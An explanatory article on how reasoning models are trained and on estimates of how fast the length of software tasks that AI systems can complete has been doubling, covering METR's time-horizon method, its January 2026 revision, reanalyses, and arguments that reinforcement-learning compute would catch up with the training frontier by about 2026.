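# Compute limits on reasoning models and the doubling time of AI task length

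## What are reasoning models, and what does the task-length doubling time measure?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long written chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and the other leading developers soon followed. Around the same time, the length of software task that the best AI systems can complete began to double faster. Readers need to know how developers make these models and what "task length" means here to judge whether the new kind of training caused the faster doubling and whether it can continue to do so.

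### How a model learns to reason

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model on trillions of tokens of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of mathematics because they help it predict the next token. But pre-training teaches it to continue text, which only sometimes involves solving a problem.

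A small example is counting the whole numbers from 1 to 999 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. There are 499 multiples of 2 and 199 multiples of 5. Subtracting both from 999 leaves 301, which is wrong because the 99 multiples of 10 were subtracted twice. Adding them back once gives 400. A pre-trained model has seen many exercises like this and will usually write something that looks like a solution, but it will sometimes stop at 301.

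Reasoning training begins at that point and consists mainly of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from marks on its own attempts. The developer has the model write, say, 16 separate solutions, which differ because the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. A checker, which can be a very short program, compares each final answer with the stored one and awards 1 for 400 and 0 for anything else. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right. The average mark is then 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above the average and a wrong one is 0.25 below it. In a common version of the method, the training algorithm shifts the weights in proportion to those differences, so the tokens of the four right attempts become more probable and those of the twelve wrong ones less probable. The process is then repeated on a great many other problems.

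The model can learn to count multiples without being shown how. If attempts that start with a smaller case (the four such numbers up to 10 are 1, 3, 7 and 9) are correct more often, the model becomes more likely to start that way. Over many problems, the written reasoning tends to grow longer, with more checking and more abandoned approaches. The procedure needs answers that a program can mark, which is why mathematics and programming came first. It also needs problems of the right difficulty, because if all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the scores give no signal for changing the weights.

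Inference compute is the computation a model uses to answer users after training, when its weights are fixed. It rises with the length of the reasoning. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that turning on "extended thinking" in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiplied the number of tokens it wrote by 10 to 20. A reasoning model has had more training than its predecessor and also thinks for longer on each question, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to its improvement.

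### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or multiplication. The numbers are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A run of $10^{26}$ FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger than one of $10^{24}$. A quantity that quadruples every year takes about 20 months to grow by one order of magnitude.

As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, and generating text takes about 2. Pre-training a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take $6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13}$, or $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If the model then makes its 16 attempts at the counting problem, at 5,000 tokens each, generating those 80,000 tokens and training on them takes about 8 FLOP per weight per token, or $6.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Doing this for a million problems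 would add only about 1% to the compute used in pre-training. On these invented but plausible figures, a developer could expand reasoning training about a hundredfold before it used as much compute as pre-training.

Epoch AI thought that the first reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary models they were built from. It estimated that matching o1's gain over its probable parent, GPT-4o, on a test of doctoral-level science questions would have taken roughly nine times as much pre-training compute. Comparisons on other tests and with Claude models also centred on about ten times, though the Claude estimates ranged from 1 to 100. Epoch AI called these numbers highly uncertain. It had to guess which model each reasoning model was built from, and it attributed about half of the gain in the Claude models to longer thinking when answering. Even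 so, very few changes in method have produced such a large gain with so little extra training compute.

### From test results to a time horizon

Test scores are an awkward way to follow AI progress over many years, because a hard test soon becomes too easy and scores on it can't be compared with scores on its replacement. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR researcher David Rein said the aim was to have a single y-axis that could hold both the weak models of 2019 and the strong ones of today. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, chose to measure tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method.

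The original collection had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another, using rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. One of the longest tasks, making a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics chips, takes 8 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31.

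Next, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and times them on the tasks. It gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and pays bonuses for success and for speed. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 75, so a slow attempt affects the result less. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians, reports that 29% of the current tasks have no usable human time, and for those METR relies on an expert's estimate.

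The AI then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study. It works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks that give a score, METR sets the threshold for success at the level people reached.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. The curve is logistic, an S-shape running from near-certain success to near-certain failure, and its horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling of length takes up the same width. For a task of length $t$, the predicted chance of success is

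$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ and $\beta$ are the two numbers that METR adjusts, separately for each model, until the curve fits the results as well as it can. When $t$ equals $h$ the formula gives exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The other number, $\beta$, sets how steeply success falls off.

Suppose a model has $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 1. Its predicted success rate is 80% on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. For any success rate $p$, the horizon is $h(1/p - 1)^{1/\beta}$. With a gentler slope of $\beta$ = 0.8, the 50% horizon would still be an hour, but the 80% horizon would drop below 11 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the first case, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter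 than 50% horizons across the models they tested.

A horizon is thus an estimate from a fitted curve, and because the curve has only two parameters, better results can lower the estimate. In a March 2026 research note, METR (2026) took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

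### What the horizon is not

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not imply a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length also refers to a single connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at the same time.

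METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and can be marked by a program, unlike most paid work, so the horizon does not measure the share of jobs that AI can do. The human times also come from people new to the project. When contractors fixed issues in METR's own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so a task that METR counts as eight hours may take someone familiar with the project far less time. Horizons also depend on the type of task. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a graphical interface, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

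### From horizons to a doubling time

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, which is how long the best models' horizon takes to double. From 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months.

The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, but much of that uncertainty is common to all models. If the tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests, every horizon is overestimated by a similar factor and the doubling time barely changes. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in an independent reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*,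 that a systematic error in the human completion times as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried.

Errors that grow with task length are more serious because they change the slope of the trend line. Most of the longest tasks have no human timings, and METR has acknowledged that if its estimates for them are consistently too high or too low, it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady doubling time therefore does not necessarily mean steady progress in the underlying ability.

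Doubling times are easier to compare as yearly growth. A year holds $12/d$ doublings if $d$ is the doubling time in months, so the horizon grows in a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

A doubling time of seven months multiplies task length by 3.3 each year. A doubling time of four months multiplies it by 8, and one of 3.6 months by about 10. Starting from one hour, task length would reach about 11 hours after two years at the seven-month pace and 64 hours at the four-month pace.

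Since 2024 the measured pace has been close to the faster of those two. It may have come from developers rapidly enlarging a stage of training that began as a small part of the total. If so, the pace should slow once that stage is a large part, which some analysts in 2025 expected to happen around 2026. Did the fast doubling depend on that one-time expansion, and has it begun to slow now that the expansion should be ending?

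## How fast has task length been doubling, and when did the pace pick up?

Any explanation of the speed-up depends on its size and start date. Most of the evidence on both comes from METR, whose estimates changed as it tested new models and replaced some of its tasks.

### The seven-month trend

The trend that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025 ran from GPT-2, which had a horizon of about two seconds in 2019, to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 59 minutes. That is nearly eleven doublings in six years. Their fitted line gave a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. Using 80% success instead of 50% gave almost the same doubling time, 213 days.

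METR's first estimate used only nine models, all from 2023 and 2024, which showed a doubling about every six months on tasks of a minute or longer. Only two of the nine dated from 2023, and leaving those out cut the estimate to about three months. METR judged this estimate too unstable to extrapolate from, so it wrote 66 new tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds, short enough to measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and extended the trend back to 2019. Using only the models from 2023 onwards, without the short tasks, gave a doubling time of 191 days, close to the figure for the full six years. Seven months is therefore a reasonable long-run average, but it is weak evidence about the pace in any one year.

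Kwa and colleagues already suspected that task length grew faster in 2024. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both lay above the long-run trend line, but the gap was hard to distinguish from noise, with only six models from 2024 and early 2025. A later version of the paper added o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. If the old trend still held, a model would land as far above the line as o3 did by chance about 6 times in 1,000.

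The March 2025 paper also offered the explanation that developers had begun using reinforcement learning to train models to carry out many steps towards a goal. Kwa and colleagues wrote that this could be a one-time boost, with growth slowing once developers had used up the easy gains, but they thought it more likely that such training would raise the growth rate above its 2019–2024 level.

Their forecast starts from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and doubles it every 218 days, so AI would reach tasks that take a person a month of working hours in about 4.8 years. That date would slip by only 0.6 years if every horizon were overestimated by a factor of two, but by another 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

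In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt noted that the same data would also fit a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by growth at nearly the old rate. On METR's logarithmic plot, a one-time jump raises the line without changing its slope, while a lasting acceleration makes the line steeper, but the two look much alike for the first few months. Greenblatt had also thought that a big expansion of reinforcement learning might produce an eight-hour horizon by that summer, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours. For the next two years, Greenblatt forecast a doubling about every 170 days.

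Estimates of the doubling time for 2024 alone were especially uncertain. Kwa and colleagues got 104 days from the 2024 models in the first version of their paper and 143 in the later one, while Greenblatt got 185. With so few models, the result depends heavily on which ones an analyst includes and how they fit the trend line.

### What the January 2026 revision changed

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published at the end of January 2026, revised the test itself. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also moved its testing to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models of their day to affect the trend.

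| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks | Yearly growth at the revised pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. METR gave none for the fits from 2024 onwards, which use the fewest models and cover the shortest period. The long-run figure barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. However, the six-year data fit a straight line slightly less well than before, as one would expect if the recent part had become steeper.

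METR attributed the change in the trend since 2023 to lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 came out 986 days apart, and the same two models give a shorter doubling time on the new tasks than on the old ones. On the old tasks, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 289, which is 5.7 doublings, or one every 172 days. On the new tasks, it rose from 3.5 minutes to 320, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 151 days.

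The new software accounted for little of this. When METR ran three models on the new tasks under both systems, o3's result was 116 minutes on the old system and 119 on the new one, and the other two models' results differed by about a minute. METR concluded that the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revised trend measures a slightly different quantity. It considered the new collection better overall, but had no fixed rule for choosing tasks that would make either figure the correct one.

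The revision strengthened the case that growth had sped up. On the original tasks, the doubling-time interval for models since 2023 overlapped heavily with the interval for the whole period. On the revised tasks, the interval for models since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, just below the original long-run interval of 162 to 223 days. This comparison is rough because the two fits share many models and tasks, so their errors are not independent.

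In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalled being unsure on 14 January, two weeks before the revision, whether the recent pace was really faster. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra raised the median guess only to 24 hours.

### Dating the break

A second measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), helps date the change. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score, using a statistical model that estimates how hard each benchmark is. Unlike METR's hours, ECI points aren't a natural unit, but the index isn't tied to a single set of tasks. Epoch AI looked for the date at which the trend in the best ECI score changed slope, and found a 90% acceleration in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. The same search on METR's horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.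 A 40% faster rate would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

In METR's data, the pace picked up in October, a month after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which is consistent with those models causing the change. In the ECI, it picked up in April, five months before the release and too early for them to have caused it. The dates are too imprecise to draw strong conclusions from this gap, since leading models come out months apart and ECI scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. But something else may have begun improving models before o1.

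### Testing eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared curves by how well they predicted results withheld from the fit. A flexible curve can always bend to follow past points, so it is easy to find a change in slope in data one has already seen. The paper used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's revised 50% horizons, and two other measures. Epoch AI built one of these from mathematics tests, including high-school competition problems and the much harder FrontierMath. The other came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code.

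On each measure Epoch AI fitted eight curves. The simplest was a straight line, with the same rate of progress throughout. Another allowed at most one change of slope, at whatever date the data favoured. Five more accelerated smoothly, from a curve that steepens very gradually to a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity at a finite date. The remaining candidate gave reasoning models and other models a straight line each:

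$$y = a_{\text{r}} + b_{\text{r}}\,t \quad \text{(reasoning)}, \qquad y = a_{\text{o}} + b_{\text{o}}\,t \quad \text{(other)}$$

Here $y$ is the score and $t$ is time. Each line has its own starting level $a$ and slope $b$, so this candidate can represent a one-off jump, a faster pace or both.

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window validation. For METR's horizons, it fitted every curve to the models available up to January 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the later results. It then repeated this, adding one model each time, until it reached the end of the data. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly to avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. Finally, it checked whether a different curve would rank first if it dropped single data points or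 blocks of 10% of the days.

The ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than following a single straight line from 2023. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across the three. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. In an earlier comparison on the ECI alone, Epoch AI found that the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, a ratio within the same range.

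The steeper slope for reasoning models counts against the idea that o3 was a one-time jump followed by a return to the old rate, because that would give two parallel lines. If other models had a doubling time of seven months, a slope two to three times as steep would mean a doubling every 2.3 to 3.5 months. That is closer to METR's estimate of 89 days for models since 2024 than to its estimate of 131 days since 2023, which comes from one line drawn through both kinds of model.

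Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate, because several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Jonas Moss (2026) found the same problem with METR's revised data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Four growth curves fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the shape of the speed-up, and some of the curves that fit have no sudden break.

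A single straight line fit the WeirdML V2 results best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggested that the benchmark's format might explain this. A model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on working under such limits. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a change.

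### Several changes at once

The word "reasoning" in these comparisons covers more than one change. Epoch AI listed three that arrived within a few months of each other: heavier use of reinforcement learning after pre-training, models writing out long chains of reasoning, and more inference compute. Any one of these, or a combination, could have caused a break in the trend in late 2024, so we can't tell from the timing which was responsible.

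Separating reasoning models from other models does not solve this problem. In one of Epoch AI's versions of the data, a model counts only if it beats every earlier model, and nearly all the models that have done so since late 2024 are reasoning models. Splitting the data by kind of model is therefore almost the same as splitting it by date, so the steeper trend line for reasoning models also reflects whatever else changed around that time.

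The subjects tested provide a little evidence that reinforcement learning drove the acceleration. All three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so an acceleration driven by it should appear there first. But developers also targeted those subjects in other ways, and long reasoning is especially useful in them. WeirdML, the exception, is similarly ambiguous. Its format is far from what developers trained for, which fits an explanation based on reinforcement learning, but its limit on attempts and tools also restricts what a model can gain from extra work at answering time. Because the three measures that sped up overlap in subject matter, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

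The difference matters because reinforcement learning could run out of room for rapid growth while developers could still increase inference compute, or the reverse. Separating their effects requires experiments that vary one factor and hold the others fixed.

### How firm is a doubling time?

All of this assumes that METR's scale is sound enough for a change in slope to be meaningful. Two reanalyses in late 2026 tested different parts of that assumption.

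Nguyen and Fithian examined the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They drew on item-response theory, the statistics behind standardised tests, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Applied to 228 tasks and 26 models, a simple version of their equation is

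$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task of human length $t$, $\alpha$ is the model's ability, and $\beta$ is a slope common to all models. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. In METR's method $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve that can bend where the data call for it, and required only that difficulty never fall as tasks get longer.

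METR had written in January that some kind of spline would be better than its two-parameter curve, but it kept the curve partly because the curve was easier to understand. In March, METR tried fitting a separate spline for each model and got no better predictions. Nguyen and Fithian had all 26 models share a single shape, so every result helped determine it. They repeatedly fitted their equation to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. On average, their equation beat the best straight-line version on all twelve of their accuracy measures.

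The shared curve is close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A small gain in ability that takes a model past the difficulty of that stretch can raise its horizon from 2 minutes to 30. That is almost four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the seven-month pace.

The flat stretch mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The fits from 2023 onwards begin with the GPT-4 models, so a distortion in that part of METR's scale could have created the apparent speed-up.

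The ability scores suggest that the bend in METR's trend isn't just a result of treating human time as a straight-line measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled each leading model's ability score, $\alpha$, and found it almost identical to METR's published horizon, with an $R^2$ of 0.996 on a logarithmic scale. Estimating $\alpha$ this way doesn't require the straight-line assumption, so a bend that appears in both measures cannot come from that assumption alone. In effect, METR's method had been tracking ability rather than a time horizon in the strict sense. Nguyen and Fithian did not challenge the exponential growth itself, but they warned that tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours could bring new flat or steep stretches. A flat stretch would make later doublings come easily.

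ErnestScribbler tested how METR's estimates of human completion times affect its results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and leaves out failed human attempts, although people who fail might have needed longer than those who succeed. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the confidence intervals on horizons by 14%, and accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time still changed by less than 10%.

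Errors that grow with task length could change the doubling time by more, in either direction. METR found that noise in task lengths had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5 but probably inflated those of the most capable models tested by March 2026. The tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated, so the newest models get credit for longer work than they did. Correcting for this would lengthen the doubling time. ErnestScribbler raised the possibility of an opposite error, in which METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish sooner than a typical professional. The long tasks would then be recorded as shorter than they should be, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the unpublished data needed to test this.

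METR found that reasonable alternatives to its success curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, which suggests the likely size of such errors. A 35% cut is 0.6 of a doubling. There are 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, so taking 0.6 off the end lengthens the average doubling time by about a tenth. Over only three doublings, the same error lengthens it by about a quarter.

The choice of tasks matters more than either reanalysis could show, because both used METR's existing tasks. METR considers task choice the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, often a factor of two in each direction. The January revision kept most of the old tasks but still shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, twice the largest shift ErnestScribbler found from changing the human times.

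## Why was reasoning training expected to run out of room to grow quickly by 2026?

In early 2025, reasoning training was cheap, which was a reason to expect faster progress. Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1, while leading developers often spent tens of millions of dollars on pre-training a single model. Epoch AI therefore expected much better results soon, as developers increased their spending on reinforcement learning by a few orders of magnitude.

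In a May 2025 article for Epoch AI, Josh You, an analyst at the institute, argued from three premises: the compute used in reasoning training was growing about tenfold every few months, the compute frontier was growing about fourfold a year, and reasoning training was probably less than three orders of magnitude below the frontier. If all three are true, reasoning training catches up with the frontier within a year or so. Once it reaches that compute ceiling, it can grow only as fast as the total training budget.

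### How fast each quantity was growing

The tenfold figure comes from a chart that OpenAI showed when it announced o3. The chart plots scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute, and shows the final version of o3 with ten times the compute of o1. OpenAI released o3 four months after the full version of o1.

The presenters did not say which compute the horizontal axis measured. Josh You inferred that it was only the compute used for reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart had 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored about 25% on AIME. Leading models struggled with AIME until late 2024, so a model with that little total compute, including pre-training, would probably have failed almost every problem. If the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would also have had to train many versions of o1 from models that had barely begun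 pre-training, which makes little sense.

A tenfold increase every four months is a thousandfold increase a year. That rate comes from only two models, so it is the weakest part of the evidence.

The growth rate of frontier training compute is better established. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), expected about 3.5-fold a year instead of the 4.5-fold that Epoch AI had measured, partly because training runs had been getting longer during the measured period and that was unlikely to continue. The exact rate matters less here, because both figures are far below a thousandfold.

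### How much compute the first reasoning models used

OpenAI did not disclose how much compute o1's reasoning training took, so Josh You looked for clues in other models and in remarks by people in the industry.

R1 was the most useful of these, because its benchmark scores were close to o1's and DeepSeek had published much of its method. Ege Erdil reconstructed the compute in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. In each of about 8,000 rounds, the model attempted perhaps 1,024 problems 64 times each, and an attempt averaged about 4,000 tokens. That makes

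$$8{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 64 \times 4{,}000 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{12} \text{ tokens}$$

R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. At 8 FLOP per active weight per token, its reasoning training took about $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 20% of the $3 \times 10^{24}$ that DeepSeek used to pre-train the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.

Erdil took the numbers of problems and attempts from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty in the estimate. Assuming 512 problems per round would halve the estimate. The estimate also covers only the first of two phases of reinforcement learning, and including a second phase of the same size would double it.

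DeepSeek later published figures that can be used to check the estimate in the May 2025 argument. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company ran 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours in the first phase and about 80 hours in the second, or about 142,000 chip-hours in total. An H800 can do roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. If training used 30% of that capacity, as Josh You assumed for a similar chip, the two phases together took about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, a quarter of the May 2025 estimate.

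Even if we knew exactly how much compute R1's reasoning training used, we could not infer the figure for o1. OpenAI's model was probably larger, so each training token would have taken more compute. It is also hard to say which company trained more efficiently. DeepSeek had fewer chips and so more reason to economise, but OpenAI had reportedly been working on reasoning models since 2023 and may have learned to train them with less compute.

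Reinforcement learning for reasoning took about 140,000 H100 hours for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, Nvidia's largest reasoning model of the time, according to *Llama-Nemotron* (2025). On the same assumptions, that is again about $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model from which Nvidia derived Ultra. But those hours cover only the last part of Ultra's improvement in reasoning. Nvidia first trained it to imitate worked solutions written by R1, which brought it close to R1's level, and then used reinforcement learning to surpass R1. OpenAI had no earlier reasoning model of that quality to imitate when it made o1.

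Microsoft first trained Phi-4-reasoning, a small model with 14 billion weights, on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini. Its reinforcement learning then ran for 90 rounds of 64 problems, with 8 attempts at each. If attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, which Josh You read off the middle of a graph, the model wrote about 460 million tokens and the stage took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. That is thousands of times less than R1, yet Phi-4-reasoning also had impressive benchmark scores. A good score is therefore very weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning went into a model, including o1.

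The last clue is a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* said that every company was still spending little on reasoning training, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. Companies were hurrying to spend hundreds of millions and then billions. DeepSeek-V3's $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP cost about $6 million, so at the same price $1 million buys about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and a few hundred million dollars buys more than $10^{26}$, which was roughly the frontier. Amodei knew what Anthropic spent but could only guess at OpenAI's costs, and the $0.1 million and $1 million figures may have been round numbers chosen for illustration. The essay is therefore better evidence that reasoning training was far below the frontier than of the size of the gap.

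Greenblatt started from a higher estimate. He guessed that o3's reinforcement learning had used about as much chip time as GPT-4's pre-training, which would leave room for about 30 times more with the compute companies already had. The two views differ less than they seem to, because Greenblatt was estimating o3 and the clues above bear mainly on o1. If o1 had matched the first estimate for R1, o3 would have used about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or about one-seventeenth of a frontier of $10^{26}$.

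### When the two lines meet

The catch-up date is the point where the two growth lines cross on a logarithmic plot. Let $G$ be the gap between reasoning training and the frontier in orders of magnitude, and let $r$ and $f$ be the orders of magnitude that each gains in a year. The gap shrinks by $r - f$ a year, so the catch-up time in years is

$$T = \frac{G}{r - f}$$

The gap between $6 \times 10^{23}$ and $10^{26}$ is a factor of 167, or 2.2 orders of magnitude. Growing tenfold every four months adds 3.0 orders of magnitude a year, while growing fourfold a year adds 0.6. At those rates, catching up takes $2.2 / (3.0 - 0.6)$, or about 0.9 years, which would be around December 2025 if counted from R1's release in January. Josh You allowed for a tenfold increase every three to five months and concluded that the two would probably converge by 2026.

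The table gives the catch-up time in months for other starting levels and another frontier, always with the frontier growing fourfold a year.

| Reasoning compute and frontier | Gap, orders of magnitude | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 by Erdil's estimate, frontier $10^{26}$ | 2.2 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| R1 from DeepSeek's chip-hours, frontier $10^{26}$ | 2.8 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
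| R1 by Erdil's estimate, frontier $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 2.9 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| o3 at ten times Erdil's estimate for R1, frontier $10^{26}$ | 1.2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| o3 by Greenblatt's estimate, 30 times below the frontier | 1.5 | 5 | 7 | 10 |

The first three rows start from January 2025 and the last two from o3's release in April. All fifteen dates fall between August 2025 and August 2026. The range is narrow because, at the middle pace, a tenfold error in the starting level moves the date by only five months. The poor evidence about o1 therefore weakens the argument only slightly.

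The growth rate matters much more. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, seven months before o3. If the tenfold increase took those seven months instead of four, reasoning training compute was growing by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year, and the catch-up time in the first row becomes two years, ending in early 2027. If compute grew tenfold a year, catching up would take more than five years.

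If reasoning compute drove the fast doubling in task length, slower growth in that compute would not make the fast doubling last. The slower the growth, the less of the speed-up it can explain, and growth fast enough to cause a sharp speed-up would have used up the available room within a year or two.

Reasoning training has to share the compute budget with pre-training, so it runs out of room to grow quickly before it uses all the compute available at the frontier. If its ceiling is half of that compute, it reaches the ceiling about six weeks sooner than if it could use all of it.

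In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time writing its attempts one token after another, and while it writes, the chips spend more time fetching weights from memory than calculating. One commenter on the LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* worked through an example in which the chips reached about 12% of their full speed during this writing, against a typical 40% in pre-training, so each FLOP took three to four times as much chip time. Developers pay for chip time, so by that measure reasoning training would reach parity with pre-training two or three months earlier than a count of FLOP suggests. The commenter thought in 2025 that reasoning training might already be catching up.

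### Why the first steps were cheap

Reasoning training could grow a thousandfold a year for a while because it was a small part of the total cost of training a model. Suppose a developer spends $30 million on pre-training and $0.3 million on reasoning training. Increasing reasoning training tenfold raises the total from $30.3 million to $33 million, an increase of 9%.

If the developer starts from parity instead, with $30 million on each stage, the same tenfold increase takes the total from $60 million to $330 million, or 5.5 times as much. In general, when reasoning training costs a fraction $s$ of pre-training, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by

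$$\frac{1 + 10s}{1 + s}$$

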